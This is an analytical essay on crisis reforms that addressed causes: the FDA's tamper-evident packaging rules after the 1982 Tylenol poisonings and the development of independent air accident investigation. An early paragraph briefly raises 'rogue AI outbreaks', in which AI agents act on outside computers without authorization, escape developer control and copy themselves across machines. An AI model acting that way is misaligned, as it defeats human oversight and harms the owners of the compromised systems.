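# Crisis responses that addressed root causes: Tylenol tampering, air accidents and ozone depletion

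## What it means for a crisis response to address the cause

Governments, regulators and companies usually respond to a disaster by passing a law, rewriting a standard, redesigning a product or setting up an agency. Some of these reforms make similar disasters less likely, but others address only the specifics of the last one, and the same harm happens again in a slightly different way. Public attention fades quickly after a disaster, so an ineffective reform may also use up the best chance to make an effective one.

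Three cases in which the reform largely worked help to show what it means to address the cause of a crisis. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that somebody had laced with cyanide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by requiring tamper-evident packaging, which shows when somebody has opened it but is not hard to open.

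The second case is aviation. Many countries have an independent body investigate air accidents. This body neither regulates nor operates the aviation system, and it does not assign legal blame. It publishes its findings with safety recommendations, which the recipients may decline.

The third is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty under which governments phased out ozone-depleting substances. These chemicals, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine or bromine in the stratosphere, which destroy the ozone there.

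The same question arises for a newer kind of accident, the rogue AI outbreak, in which AI agents act on outside computers without authorization and beyond their developer's control. The agents may also copy themselves from one machine to the next. An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

### Focusing events

A focusing event, in political science, is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 but defined it loosely. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, gave a more precise definition in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers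 and the public at virtually the same time. He included the word "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

The Chicago poisonings and airliner crashes fit this definition closely. Ozone depletion fits it badly, because scientists pieced the problem together over years. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, argue that slow problems more often reach governments through indicators, which are statistics that pile up until somebody acts on them. They exclude even COVID-19 from the classic definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm built up over months. The boundary is not sharp, since *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the same pandemic as a prime example of a focusing event.

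A focusing event draws attention to a problem, which can help change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But attention does not determine the response. School shootings repeatedly dominate the political agenda in the United States but seldom change policy because, as DeLeo and colleagues explain, the opposing camps flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. They also warn against treating a new statute as proof of learning, since many such laws only give more money to existing programmes.

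In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), Birkland sorts the ways officials respond to disasters. Sometimes they change policy at once with no analysis; his example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed right after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sometimes they publish an inquiry that states the obvious or protects the government, as he thinks the White House did after Hurricane Katrina. They may also reform without regard to the inquiry. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, was created two days before the commission on the September 11 attacks. Other investigations are thorough but lead to no change, and he puts some aviation safety inquiries in this group. Careful findings only occasionally lead to a matching change, as they did after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. After the investigating board reported,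 NASA required much closer inspection of heat shields and took steps against the foam debris that could damage the wings.

The reorganization after September 11 is an example of a response that missed the cause. Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which supports states and cities after floods and storms, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Yet the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had worked reasonably well. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that poor intelligence gathering and weak immigration controls better explain why nobody stopped the attacks, and FEMA was responsible for neither. He also argues that the emphasis on terrorism then left the country less able to deal with natural disasters. It is harder to say how much of that loss the reorganization caused, because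 by his account FEMA was already in decline by mid-2001.

To separate such cases from better ones, Birkland's second book on the subject, *Lessons of Disaster*, uses the word "learning" only when policymakers deliberately use what the event revealed to design a better policy. Birkland writes that press coverage, a problem that matters to a large part of the public, organized advocates, and policy ideas that existed before the event all help to turn awareness into policy. An idea that existed before the event may be the right remedy, but it may also be something its backers wanted anyway.

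### The dispute over "root cause"

Many safety researchers would object to the phrase "root cause", though it seems to offer a simple way to tell good reforms from bad ones that treat symptoms.

Richard Cook, a physician who worked on patient safety at the University of Chicago, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that catastrophes in complex systems have no isolated cause. Hospitals, power plants and transport systems all run with many small faults at once, and their layers of defence catch most of them. A catastrophe happens when several faults coincide, each necessary but none sufficient. In Cook's view, people who name a single cause are satisfying a social need to blame something specific.

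Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, are milder. Root cause analysis is a family of methods for working out how and why an incident happened, which hospitals borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think it has value, but that the name leads investigators to look for a single, linear story. Teams may also stop once they find a cause that the hospital can deal with and that embarrasses nobody senior. Some practitioners already allow for several causes, so part of the disagreement is about the term. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, for example, applies the method to long-term care and assumes from the start that several causes add up.

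Investigators have a lot of freedom in which causes they identify. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, describes a case in which a patient received another patient's medicine. One team asking "why?" five times might trace the error from an unchecked wristband to a missing wristband, a broken printer, a label jam and finally poor product design. Another might start from two patients with similar names in one room and end at a workplace culture of just getting the job done. Both would be right. A full diagram of the incident shows more than 75 causes and contributing factors, on about 30 pathways.

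So naming one cause is a choice, but some choices can be better than others. Card gives the example of a device that would make it impossible to give a drug without first checking the wristband. With that device in place, the printer, the purchasing process and the staff shortage would no longer matter for preventing this error. The link nearest to the harm can therefore be a better target than the deepest one. A healthier workplace culture would improve almost everything else in the hospital too, but deeper links like this are much harder to change.

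Injury researchers have long asked where they can interrupt the sequence of events that leads to an injury, rather than searching for its root cause. Runyan and Baker, in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, trace this approach to William Haddon, a road-safety researcher who set out ten "countermeasure strategies" in the 1970s. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists the strategies, which range from eliminating a hazard, through putting a barrier between the hazard and the person, to treating and rehabilitating the injured.

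A causal chain is the sequence of conditions and acts without which the harm would not have happened. It often branches like a tree, as Card's diagram shows. The point of intervention is the link that a reform acts on. A targeted reform acts on a link that was necessary for the harm and would be necessary for it to happen again, and it places a limited burden on everything else.

The clause about cost is needed because a response can address a real cause and still undermine the purpose of what it is meant to protect. Card describes how swarms of midges, dazzled by the lights at dusk, flew into the walls of the Lincoln Memorial in Washington and dirtied them. An entomologist advised switching the lights on an hour later, and the number of midges fell by about 85 percent. But tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to photograph the monument complained every day, and the change was reversed.

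Cook also objects to reforms that look targeted. He thinks remedies aimed at the end of the chain of events do little, because the mix of hidden faults keeps changing and an identical accident was already very unlikely. Each new remedy also adds complexity, and with it new ways to fail. This objection seems right about a fix that fits only the details of one accident. It is much weaker where every future case must pass through the same link in the chain, and whether a given harm has such a link must be determined case by case.

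### Five links to a poisoned capsule

The Chicago Tylenol murders are a useful example because the causal chain is short. Investigators concluded that someone had put cyanide into the capsules after they reached store shelves, according to the FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994). The package met every federal requirement of the time, but it wasn't designed to show whether someone had opened it. A death like this requires a poisoner, a poison, a capsule that can be opened and closed again, an unguarded shelf, and a buyer who notices nothing. Removing any one of these would prevent the death, so that test alone can't identify which is the root cause.

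The poisoner is morally responsible for the Tylenol deaths, and addressing that cause means finding and punishing the person. More than four decades later, prosecutors have charged nobody with the murders. An arrest would have stopped one person and perhaps deterred some others, but the next poisoner would have had the same easy access to the medicine.

A response aimed at the poison would control who can buy cyanide. This would burden its legitimate industrial users, and a determined killer could switch to another substance.

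The capsule is a more promising link. A two-piece hard gelatin capsule can be opened by hand, refilled and closed again, and the FDA's 1994 proposal reported that every known death from contaminated over-the-counter medicine had involved this form. The agency seriously considered a ban but decided against it, both in that proposal and in the final rule of the same title (1998), because many people find capsules easiest to swallow, some ingredients do not survive being pressed into tablets, and timed-release medicines sometimes need the form. It also feared that a ban would mislead buyers into thinking that other products were tamper-proof. A narrower measure is to seal the two halves together so that they are hard to separate and rejoin without leaving marks.

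Shops could guard capsules by moving them behind the pharmacy counter, but customers could then no longer compare products easily, and shops might stock fewer products because space there is scarce. Members of the public also proposed video surveillance of the shelves. The FDA saw some merit in that but preferred sealed packaging, which it expected to protect buyers at low cost.

The remaining cause is that the buyer doesn't notice the tampering, and tamper-evident packaging addresses it. The packaging shows the next person who opens the box that someone has already been inside, though it can't keep a determined person out. This is a fairly modest aim, but it applies widely, because a broken seal gives the same warning whatever the poison or motive and can protect buyers of tablets and liquids as well as capsules. Manufacturers could add the seal and still sell the same product on open shelves.

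The seal relies on the buyer to look. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* gives three considerations for choosing among countermeasures: how effective they are, what they cost, and how far they reduce the cooperation required of individuals. The seal does well on cost but worse on cooperation than a ban or a locked counter, which would protect even a buyer who is tired, ill or in a hurry. The FDA accepted this openly, writing that no package is tamper-proof and that consumers must take some responsibility for protecting themselves.

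### A test in four parts

A crisis response counts as having addressed the cause, in the sense used from here on, if it meets four conditions:

1. Investigators established the causal chain.
2. The reform acts on a link that future cases would share.
3. The harm fell, and the reform is a plausible explanation of the fall.
4. Somebody corrected the reform when it fell short.

Requiring an established causal chain rules out reforms like the transfer of FEMA, which had little to do with what went wrong. Some facts can still remain unknown. The police never learned who poisoned the Tylenol capsules, but investigators learned where in the supply chain it happened, which was enough for the packaging rule.

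Even a well-investigated incident can lead to a reform that fits only that incident. Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The inquiry found that there were two lenses in the operating room, that an assistant had brought in the wrong one, and that a double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon personally responsible for selecting the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon selected the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient. The protocol had moved the choice from one fallible person to another, and a wrong lens could still reach the patient's eye.

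Showing that the reform reduced the harm is often the hardest part. Malicious poisonings of medicines are rare, so several years without one are weak evidence that a reform worked, and in Cook's view the exact accident was unlikely to recur anyway. The FDA conceded that it could not predict precisely how many lives its 1998 requirements would save. Governments can, however, measure how much of a chemical is produced. The strength of the evidence will therefore vary between cases, and for some it will only be possible to say that the reform plausibly reduced the harm.

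The condition about correction is needed because first attempts tend to be incomplete, even when they act on the right link in the causal chain. The FDA amended the 1982 packaging rule in 1989 and again in 1998, each time after more people had died from poisoned capsules.

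## Tamper-evident packaging after the 1982 Tylenol poisonings

Seven people, one of them twelve years old, died within about three days in late September and early October 1982 after taking poisoned Tylenol capsules. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary McNeil Laboratories made the drug, halted production and recalled more than 31 million bottles (EBSCO, *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol*). In the master's thesis *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, Hamm (1983) counted only eight bottles with poisoned capsules, a few in each. The poisoner seems to have left them at the front of shop displays, where they sold quickly.

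Copycat crimes followed the poisonings. The FDA cited tampering incidents across the country when it explained its new packaging rules in the Federal Register (1983), and members of the public pointed out that several involved food. The agency received about 375 comments on the tampering.

### Why it mattered where the poison went in

Investigators traced the poisoning to the shops by ruling out the factory. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cyanide, Tylenol and How Free Markets Make You Safer*, an article from a free-market advocacy group, the only other possibility was that someone had taken bottles from the shelves, filled capsules with cyanide and put the bottles back later. All seven deaths were around Chicago, which fits this account, because Tylenol was a national brand and a batch poisoned at the plant would probably have killed people in several cities.

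The poison went in after the bottles had left the factory, so a seal that the manufacturer put on at the end of the production line could show whether anyone had opened the bottle since. If an employee had poisoned the capsules on the line, the seal would have gone on over the cyanide and made a lethal bottle look safe. The remedy would then have been to guard the plant or test each batch.

The finding also gave Johnson & Johnson a good excuse, since it had shipped a sound product, but the company chose not to rely on it. Alan Hilburg, who advised the company for the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, recalled in an interview quoted in Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) that they expected the public to judge them by their response rather than the cause. On November 11, 1982, 43 days after the first deaths, the company presented a new Tylenol package with three seals.

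### The rule of November 1982

By then the FDA had already published its packaging rule, on November 5, about five weeks after the deaths. It took comments only afterwards. Child-resistant caps had taken much longer. According to Hamm, the US government began in the early 1960s with publicity campaigns that told adults to keep household poisons away from children. It turned to packaging in 1970, after the campaigns had failed.

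The FDA could act quickly partly because it did not need a new law. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is "adulterated" if its maker departs from current good manufacturing practice, and "misbranded" if its label omits material facts. The FDA treated protection against tampering as part of good manufacturing practice, so medicine in an unsealed bottle was now legally adulterated even if nothing was wrong with the medicine itself. It also treated the presence of a seal as a material fact that the label had to disclose.

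Two commenters challenged the FDA's power to set a date after which shops could not sell old stock. They argued that the deadline was retroactive because the bottles had been lawful when the manufacturers filled them. The FDA replied that the constitutional ban on retroactive laws applies only to criminal penalties, and that firms had more than a year to comply.

The technology was also ready. Manufacturers had used seals since the early 1900s, mostly to prevent pilferage and to stop shoppers from sampling products or switching caps to get a lower price. Hamm quotes an FDA estimate that 10 to 30 percent of the packages the rule would cover already had a suitable seal. The agency worked out designs with industry experts and took its definitions of the various seals from the Proprietary Association, the drug makers' trade group.

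The rule required a package to have an indicator or barrier to entry that could reasonably be expected to give the buyer visible evidence of tampering if it was breached or missing. The seal also had to be hard to replace, to deter a poisoner from cutting it off and putting on another. Anyone could buy plain tape, clear plastic or paper, so a seal made from these had to carry a printed mark such as a logo or a pattern. Bubble packs and foil pouches needed no mark, because their materials were not readily available to the public.

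A poisoner could also remove the seal, and a buyer new to the product might not know that anything was missing. The label therefore had to describe the seal, in a place where the description would remain if someone removed the seal. The FDA gave the example "For your protection, this bottle has an imprinted seal around the neck."

Firms could choose any seal that met the definition. The FDA listed eleven technologies only as examples, because it did not want to exclude new ones, and being listed did not guarantee approval. The agency rejected the cellulose bands then on the market, which shrink onto the bottle as they dry, because many people outside the packaging industry knew how to remove and replace them without leaving a trace. It accepted plastic bands shrunk on with heat, because removing them cleanly required knowledge of commercial packaging. A seal's adequacy thus depended partly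 on what the public knew, and an adequate seal could become inadequate if more people learned how to defeat it.

The rule covered most over-the-counter drugs and a few cosmetics, such as mouthwash, because strangers could handle them on open shelves. It did not cover prescription drugs, which a pharmacist controls until the sale. It also excluded medicines that went directly to hospitals or were sold by post or from vending machines, since strangers could not handle them beforehand. The FDA exempted insulin because pharmacies usually kept it in a refrigerator behind the counter. It exempted toothpaste because it thought tampering was both less likely and less dangerous, and skin products for similar reasons.

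One commenter wanted every seal to be visible in the shop. The FDA refused, because this would have ruled out seals under the cap, raised costs and delayed the whole programme. If buyers found a broken seal at home, they could take the bottle back.

The deadlines came in stages. Manufacturers had to seal capsules and liquids from February 7, 1983, and tablets from May 5. Shops had until February 6, 1984 to clear old stock. Hamm explains that a single early date would have made all the firms compete for the same machines and materials, and those that missed out would have had to withdraw their products. The staged dates spread the demand and protected the most vulnerable products first.

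Local governments had meanwhile started writing their own rules. Cook County, which includes Chicago, approved an ordinance in early October that required sealed containers for all over-the-counter drugs, and the city proposed a similar one. Large drug makers had a practical reason to prefer one federal standard, since a company that sold the same bottle everywhere might soon have had to meet many different definitions of "sealed". The FDA intended its rule to override any state or local packaging requirement that was not identical to it.

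### What the seals cost

The FDA expected the rule to affect about 2 billion packages a year. At one or two cents each, the seals would cost $20 million to $40 million annually, plus a one-time cost of $5 million to $10 million for new labels. The Proprietary Association predicted that consumers would pay between two and ten cents more per package.

Hamm surveyed drug makers about the new packaging in May 1983. Only 14 of the 56 companies sent usable answers, and the smallest firms did not respond. Among the four that gave a figure, new machinery added an average of 1.85 cents to the cost of each package. Production lines ran 19 percent slower on average, in some cases because workers had to do by hand what machines could not yet do. Half the companies said they would absorb the extra cost. The others planned to raise prices by an average of 7.5 cents. Hamm also checked the wholesale prices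 of 12 affected products and found that all had risen, by between 13 and 57 cents. Ordinary price increases may account for some of the rise, but she concluded that customers were paying considerably more than the packaging had cost the manufacturers.

Investors seem to have expected much larger losses. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992), by Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain, compares share prices around the poisonings with share prices around the rulemaking. Johnson & Johnson lost about 29 percent of its market value, or $2.31 billion. Another 28 drug companies together lost about $8.68 billion. Their shares fell around the packaging proceedings, not when news of the deaths broke.

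Seals alone probably don't explain a loss of that size. If they cost $40 million a year forever, the present value at a discount rate of 10 percent would be $400 million, less than a twentieth of $8.68 billion. Even at ten cents for each of the 2 billion packages, the present value would be only $2 billion. Perhaps investors feared lawsuits, stricter rules or a lasting distrust of over-the-counter medicines. Other news may also have moved the shares in those weeks. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the packaging cost, though it is good evidence that shareholders disliked what was happening.

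Johnson & Johnson had more to lose than its competitors. Before the poisonings, Tylenol held 35 percent of a $1 billion painkiller market and brought in an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the company's profits, according to Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982). The first triple-sealed bottles reached shops in December 1982, and Tylenol's market share recovered within a year, according to FTLOScience's *Why is tamper proof packaging important*. The recovery shows that buyers were willing to trust the new bottles, and why a company in this position would pay for seals whether or not a regulator required them. It does not show that the new bottles were safer.

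### Punishing the tamperer

Tamper-evident packaging does not stop a poisoner from trying again. Two members of the public told the FDA that the death penalty would stop tampering, and the agency replied that it had no power to create such a crime. Congress, which had that power, passed a bill in 1982 with sentences of up to life in prison for tampering with food, drugs, cosmetics and other products, but the President vetoed it because of unrelated provisions. The Federal Anti-Tampering Act, which made tampering with consumer products a federal crime, passed in October 1983, according to FTLOScience.

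The Act was broader than the packaging rule. It covered poisoned food as well as poisoned capsules, and it penalized the tampering itself. But a penalty deters only people who think they may be caught, and the Chicago poisoner had got away with seven murders. The Proprietary Association, a drug industry group, set up a fund for rewards of up to $700,000 to help catch tamperers, as the Pink Sheet's *PA FORESTALLED CONGRESSIONALLY MANDATED AD WARNINGS FOR ASPIRIN PRODUCTS IN LOBBYING EFFORT* reported.

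A seal can also protect the buyer of the first poisoned bottle, if the buyer checks it, whereas a prosecution comes after somebody has been hurt or a threat has come to light.

### The deaths of 1986 and 1991

Three more people died from contaminated capsules in 1986, two years after the last unsealed stock should have left the shops. The FDA decided that two-piece hard capsules needed more protection than other medicines. A 1989 amendment required manufacturers, from February 1990, to put two tamper-resistant features on the package of any product in such capsules, or one if they also sealed the capsule itself.

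In 1986 Johnson & Johnson stopped selling over-the-counter medicines in capsules. It moved Tylenol to caplets, which are solid, capsule-shaped tablets that nobody can pull apart, refill and close again.

A second seal is meant to give buyers who miss one sign of tampering another chance to notice. This works well if people overlook signs at random, but badly if some people do not look, because they will miss both seals.

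In February 1991 two people in Washington State died, and a third became gravely ill, after taking counterfeit capsules of the cold medicine Sudafed that contained cyanide. The package met the tamper-evident packaging standard, and the victims took the capsules despite tampering that the FDA described as crude. Somebody had cut the foil on the back of the blister card, and the lot numbers on the card did not match those on the carton. The counterfeit capsules were larger than real ones and had no company logo or "Sudafed" imprint. They also lacked the blue gelatin band that held the real capsules shut, and they contained a yellowish powder instead of white granules.

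The FDA set up a task force, proposed new requirements in January 1994 and issued them in November 1998. Manufacturers had to seal all two-piece hard capsules and put them in packages with at least one tamper-evident feature. The FDA reasoned that a poisoner might remove a film wrapper or band without leaving a trace that an uninformed buyer would notice, but could hardly open and rejoin a sealed capsule without obvious damage.

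This was a sensible precaution, but it does not fit the 1991 case very well. Sudafed capsules were already sealed, and the killer substituted different capsules rather than break the seal. The FDA replied that unsealed capsules from other brands gave poisoners a convenient supply of substitutes, which universal sealing would cut off. That may be true, but the people who died in 1991 had not noticed that their capsules were the wrong size and had no band, and another missing band would not obviously have alerted them.

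The second change in 1998 was to replace the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident". Packaging experts had told the FDA as early as 1983 that the old term was confusing, and several commenters had proposed the new one. Comments from organizations representing consumers and health professionals showed this confusion. They worried that old or disabled people would be unable to open the new packages, although a fragile paper seal over the mouth of a bottle met the standard. The agency kept the old term at the time because aerosol cans resist tampering without always showing it. By 1998, it thought "resistant" suggested that the package itself provided the protection, which depended on a vigilant buyer.

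The FDA estimated the one-time cost of the 1998 rule at $15.5 million. It had first assumed that 12 products still came in unsealed capsules, but a commenter counted at least 22. At $250,000 for each sealing machine, sealing 22 products would cost $5.5 million. The other $10 million was for replacing one word on the labels of thousands of packages.

These corrections took much longer than the original rule. Manufacturers did not have to seal all their capsules until November 1999, almost nine years after the Sudafed deaths. Two deaths and a crude forgery drew less attention than the 1982 poisonings, which killed seven people and led to a recall, and most of the industry had already changed its practices by 1991.

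The same requirements are still in force. As of August 2026, the eCFR's *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products* requires one tamper-evident feature on the package and, for two-piece capsules, a seal on the capsule as well. Many manufacturers do more. Shidler and Fink's *Changes in the Law Result From OTC Drug Product Tampering* describes the usual package today as a glued box around a bottle with a plastic seal over the cap and a foil seal under it.

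### Two stricter options

The FDA could have removed capsules from the shelves altogether. In 1998 it gave further reasons not to: tablets chip in transit, capsules contain fewer of the inactive ingredients that can cause allergies, and the colours and printing on capsules help doctors identify a drug after an overdose. These are real advantages, but the agency took its list from a position paper by the Nonprescription Drug Manufacturers Association, whose members sold the capsules. The Proprietary Association had also fought attempts to legislate against capsules.

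In 1994 the FDA also considered a performance standard for tamper-evident packaging, similar to the rule that a manufacturer must test a closure before calling it child-resistant. Researchers would give people a tampered package and measure how many noticed the tampering within a set time. For products that older people often buy, they would test older people. The agency admitted that its policy had so far rested on assumptions about how consumers behave, and that it needed better information.

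The manufacturers' association replied that a standard was unnecessary because the FDA already had a policy guide on acceptable packaging, according to The Tan Sheet's *FDA ESTABLISHMENT OF TRP PERFORMANCE STANDARDS*. The FDA's final rule discussed five comments on the question, three in favour of a standard and two against. The agency decided against one, reasoning that flexibility would encourage better designs and that measurements might lead to premature rankings of the technologies.

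The FDA's decision not to test whether buyers notice signs of tampering seems the weakest in this history. Two people had just died after using products whose packaging showed such signs. The agency most needed to know whether buyers notice them, and a test would have provided the answer. Ranking seals by how often people spot a breach might also have given manufacturers a reason to improve them. The FDA itself observed in 1994 that few new technologies had appeared since 1982, which suggests that flexibility had done little to encourage innovation.

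### Whether the packaging reduced the harm

The FDA wrote in 1998 that the original rule had significantly reduced the risk of tampering. Its figures are consistent with that but do not prove it. Contaminated over-the-counter medicines killed seven people in 1982, three in 1986 and two in 1991, and the agency listed no later deaths when it issued the 1998 rule. It gave no yearly count of tampering reports, so it is unclear whether fewer people tried to poison medicines or more buyers noticed the tampering in time.

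So few cases provide little evidence. Fatal poisonings had occurred roughly once every four or five years. If they had continued at random at that rate, a gap as long as the one between the Sudafed deaths and the 1998 rule would still have had a nearly one-in-five chance of occurring. The requirement to seal every capsule cannot explain the lack of fatal poisonings in those years, because it did not yet exist.

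The FDA knew of no deaths from tampered tablets or liquids before seals became compulsory, so the absence of such deaths afterwards does not show that the seals worked. Tablets were already harder to tamper with than capsules.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute credits Johnson & Johnson's response with making all over-the-counter drugs safer for the next 30 years. This is partly right, because other companies had good reason to copy a package that had rescued a brand, and the FDA accepted that many manufacturers would have adopted seals without a rule. But some firms tend not to act unless they are required to. The rule mattered most for the products still sold in unsealed capsules, any one of which could be poisoned, and there were at least 22 of these in the 1990s, after three fatal episodes.

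The move from capsules to caplets may have protected consumers as much as the seals did, since a caplet protects even people who never look at the package. By 1994, after what the FDA called a dramatic decline, fewer than 50 over-the-counter products still came in two-piece hard capsules, and between 75 and 90 percent of these already had a seal. The agency had refused to ban capsules, but manufacturers were abandoning them anyway, some perhaps because each amendment to the rules made capsules more trouble to sell. No data separate the effect of caplets from that of seals, and probably none could, because both spread in the same years.

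A seal protects buyers only if they notice that someone has tampered with it. Hugh Lockhart, a professor of packaging at Michigan State University, told the trade magazine Packaging World that a tamperer can often repair the damage fairly easily and that the public rarely notices even obvious tampering. The FDA tried to make buyers more alert with articles, brochures and a video, but it had to be careful because a loud campaign might frighten people away from useful medicines or encourage someone to tamper with them. The government's earlier attempt to prevent child poisonings through publicity gives little reason to expect this approach to work.

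Lockhart also mentioned that some people consider tampering "a social problem to which there is no engineering solution." They are right that a seal doesn't stop anyone from wanting to kill strangers, and a person who wants to can choose another product. In 1983 the FDA declined to extend its rule to food, although tampering with food had already occurred. In 1998 it left out vitamins and other dietary supplements, which the law treats separately from drugs, even when they were sold in the same two-piece capsules on the same open shelves.

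## How independent air accident investigation finds causes

The FDA wrote the rule on tamper-evident packaging and later judged whether its own rule was good enough. The United States at first regulated aviation the same way. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and enforcing safety rules, and the same staff investigated crashes. They kept their results secret until 1931, when an airliner lost a wing over Kansas, killing everyone on board, including the celebrated college football coach Knute Rockne. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*, public scrutiny of that crash forced them to end the secrecy. They eventually blamed a design flaw and banned the model from passenger service until it was corrected.

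### Separating the investigator from the regulator

Publishing the results did not make the investigators impartial. In 1935 another airliner crash killed US Senator Bronson Cutting. The department's Bureau of Air Commerce put most of the blame on the airline, while a congressional inquiry found problems with the bureau's own procedures and navigation aids. Congress concluded that the bureau worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers and was reluctant to admit that its rules might have contributed to accidents. The bureau was also supposed to promote aviation, so an honest finding could embarrass both it and the companies it was trying to help.

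In 1938 Congress gave accident investigation to a new three-member Air Safety Board, which was meant to be free from pressure by industry or government. The board lasted two years. Roosevelt (1940), in *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*, complained of friction within the board and called it "helpless" to stop accidents from recurring, because it could not change a safety rule or suspend a licence. He moved its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which could do both. His plan, *Reorg Plan 4 1940* (1940), still provided for "the independent investigation of aircraft accidents".

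Roosevelt's objection applies to any investigator that can only make recommendations. But his remedy brought back the old conflict, since the people who wrote the safety rules again had to judge whether those rules had contributed to a crash. Congress ended this arrangement in 1958, after a series of midair collisions, by giving the job of making safety rules to a new agency, now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Civil Aeronautics Board kept investigating accidents until 1967, when the new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over.

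Congress wanted the NTSB to feel free to criticize the FAA, but it put both of them inside the new Department of Transportation. The board was to have fewer than 300 employees, and a large department could handle its personnel and budget more cheaply. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), the head of the FAA and his deputy asked the board in October 1970 to let the FAA rewrite accident reports before publication, and the board refused. The two officials disliked an unreleased report that held the FAA partly responsible for a midair collision in which more than 80 people had died.

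White House aides also pressed the board's chairman to dismiss its executive director, a career civil servant and a Democrat. The director's duties passed to a former aide to a Republican senator, who had no background in aviation safety and tried unsuccessfully to change the definition of "probable cause". In 1973 a department official told the chairman that Republican members could be disciplined if the board again used its annual report to question its place in the department.

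The evidence is weaker than the committee's language suggests. The committee had a Democratic majority and was writing about the Nixon administration. Three of the board's five members wrote that they knew of no attempt by the Secretary of Transportation to influence their findings, and one of them said that nobody had used the word "discipline" to her. The FAA's attempt to change an accident report had failed. The committee replied that the appearance of independence matters as much as the reality. This seems right, because people who see the investigator as part of the department it may have to blame have little reason to believe a report that clears the department, even an honest one.

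The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, part of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-633* (1975), took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation on April 1, 1975. Congress reasoned that a proper investigation may reach conclusions critical of the industry's regulator, and that no agency could conduct one unless it was "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. *The NTSB* (2017), an article in the pilots' magazine *Interpilot*, says that a regulator that investigates itself often neglects or minimizes its own mistakes, and that many of the board's investigations lead to more recommendations for the regulator than for anyone else.

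The Act also protected the board's members and budget. The President appoints the five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board sends its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no other agency can demand to approve them first. The Act let the President remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection has been less certain since May 2025, when President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, who then sued.

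### The international rule

A plane crash may involve an airline from one country, a manufacturer from another and passengers from a dozen more. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the country where the aircraft came down leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives, and a country that lost many citizens can send an expert, who may visit the scene and see the factual information. *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an article in Uniting Aviation, the magazine of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), explains that the inquiry's sole objective is to help prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

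ICAO, the United Nations agency that maintains the annex, added these principles gradually. It adopted the first edition in 1951, but according to the amendment history in ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), it did not state the objective until the edition that applied from 1976. In 1994 it called for countries to keep proceedings about blame separate from the investigation. The requirement for an investigating authority independent of the aviation regulator took effect in 2016, after appearing in a draft amendment in ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2013).

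The annex also sets deadlines. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists them as 30 days for a preliminary factual report and 12 months for a public final report. If the final report is late, investigators should publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident. Countries do not always comply, and the convention lets them depart from an ICAO standard if they notify ICAO.

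### One investigation, step by step

On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after taking off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. The crash led to one of the largest investigations in the NTSB's history.

An airline must notify the board immediately after an accident. In this case the board sent a "go-team" within hours of the first news reports. Jim Hall, the chairman at the time, wrote in *National Transportation Safety Board* that such a team may include experts in up to 14 specialties. One expert studies the weather, another the engines, and another the crew's training and work patterns. Each leads a group of specialists from industry and government.

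Investigators next need to secure the evidence. The 1974 Act lets the board's staff enter any property that holds wreckage, inspect the relevant records and order autopsies. The board can also issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents, and a court can punish anyone who refuses. Without this power, an airline could decide which maintenance records to show. US Navy divers helped to raise the wreckage of Flight 800 from the bottom of the Atlantic. Staff then rebuilt a 94-foot section of the aircraft, including the area around its centre fuel tank.

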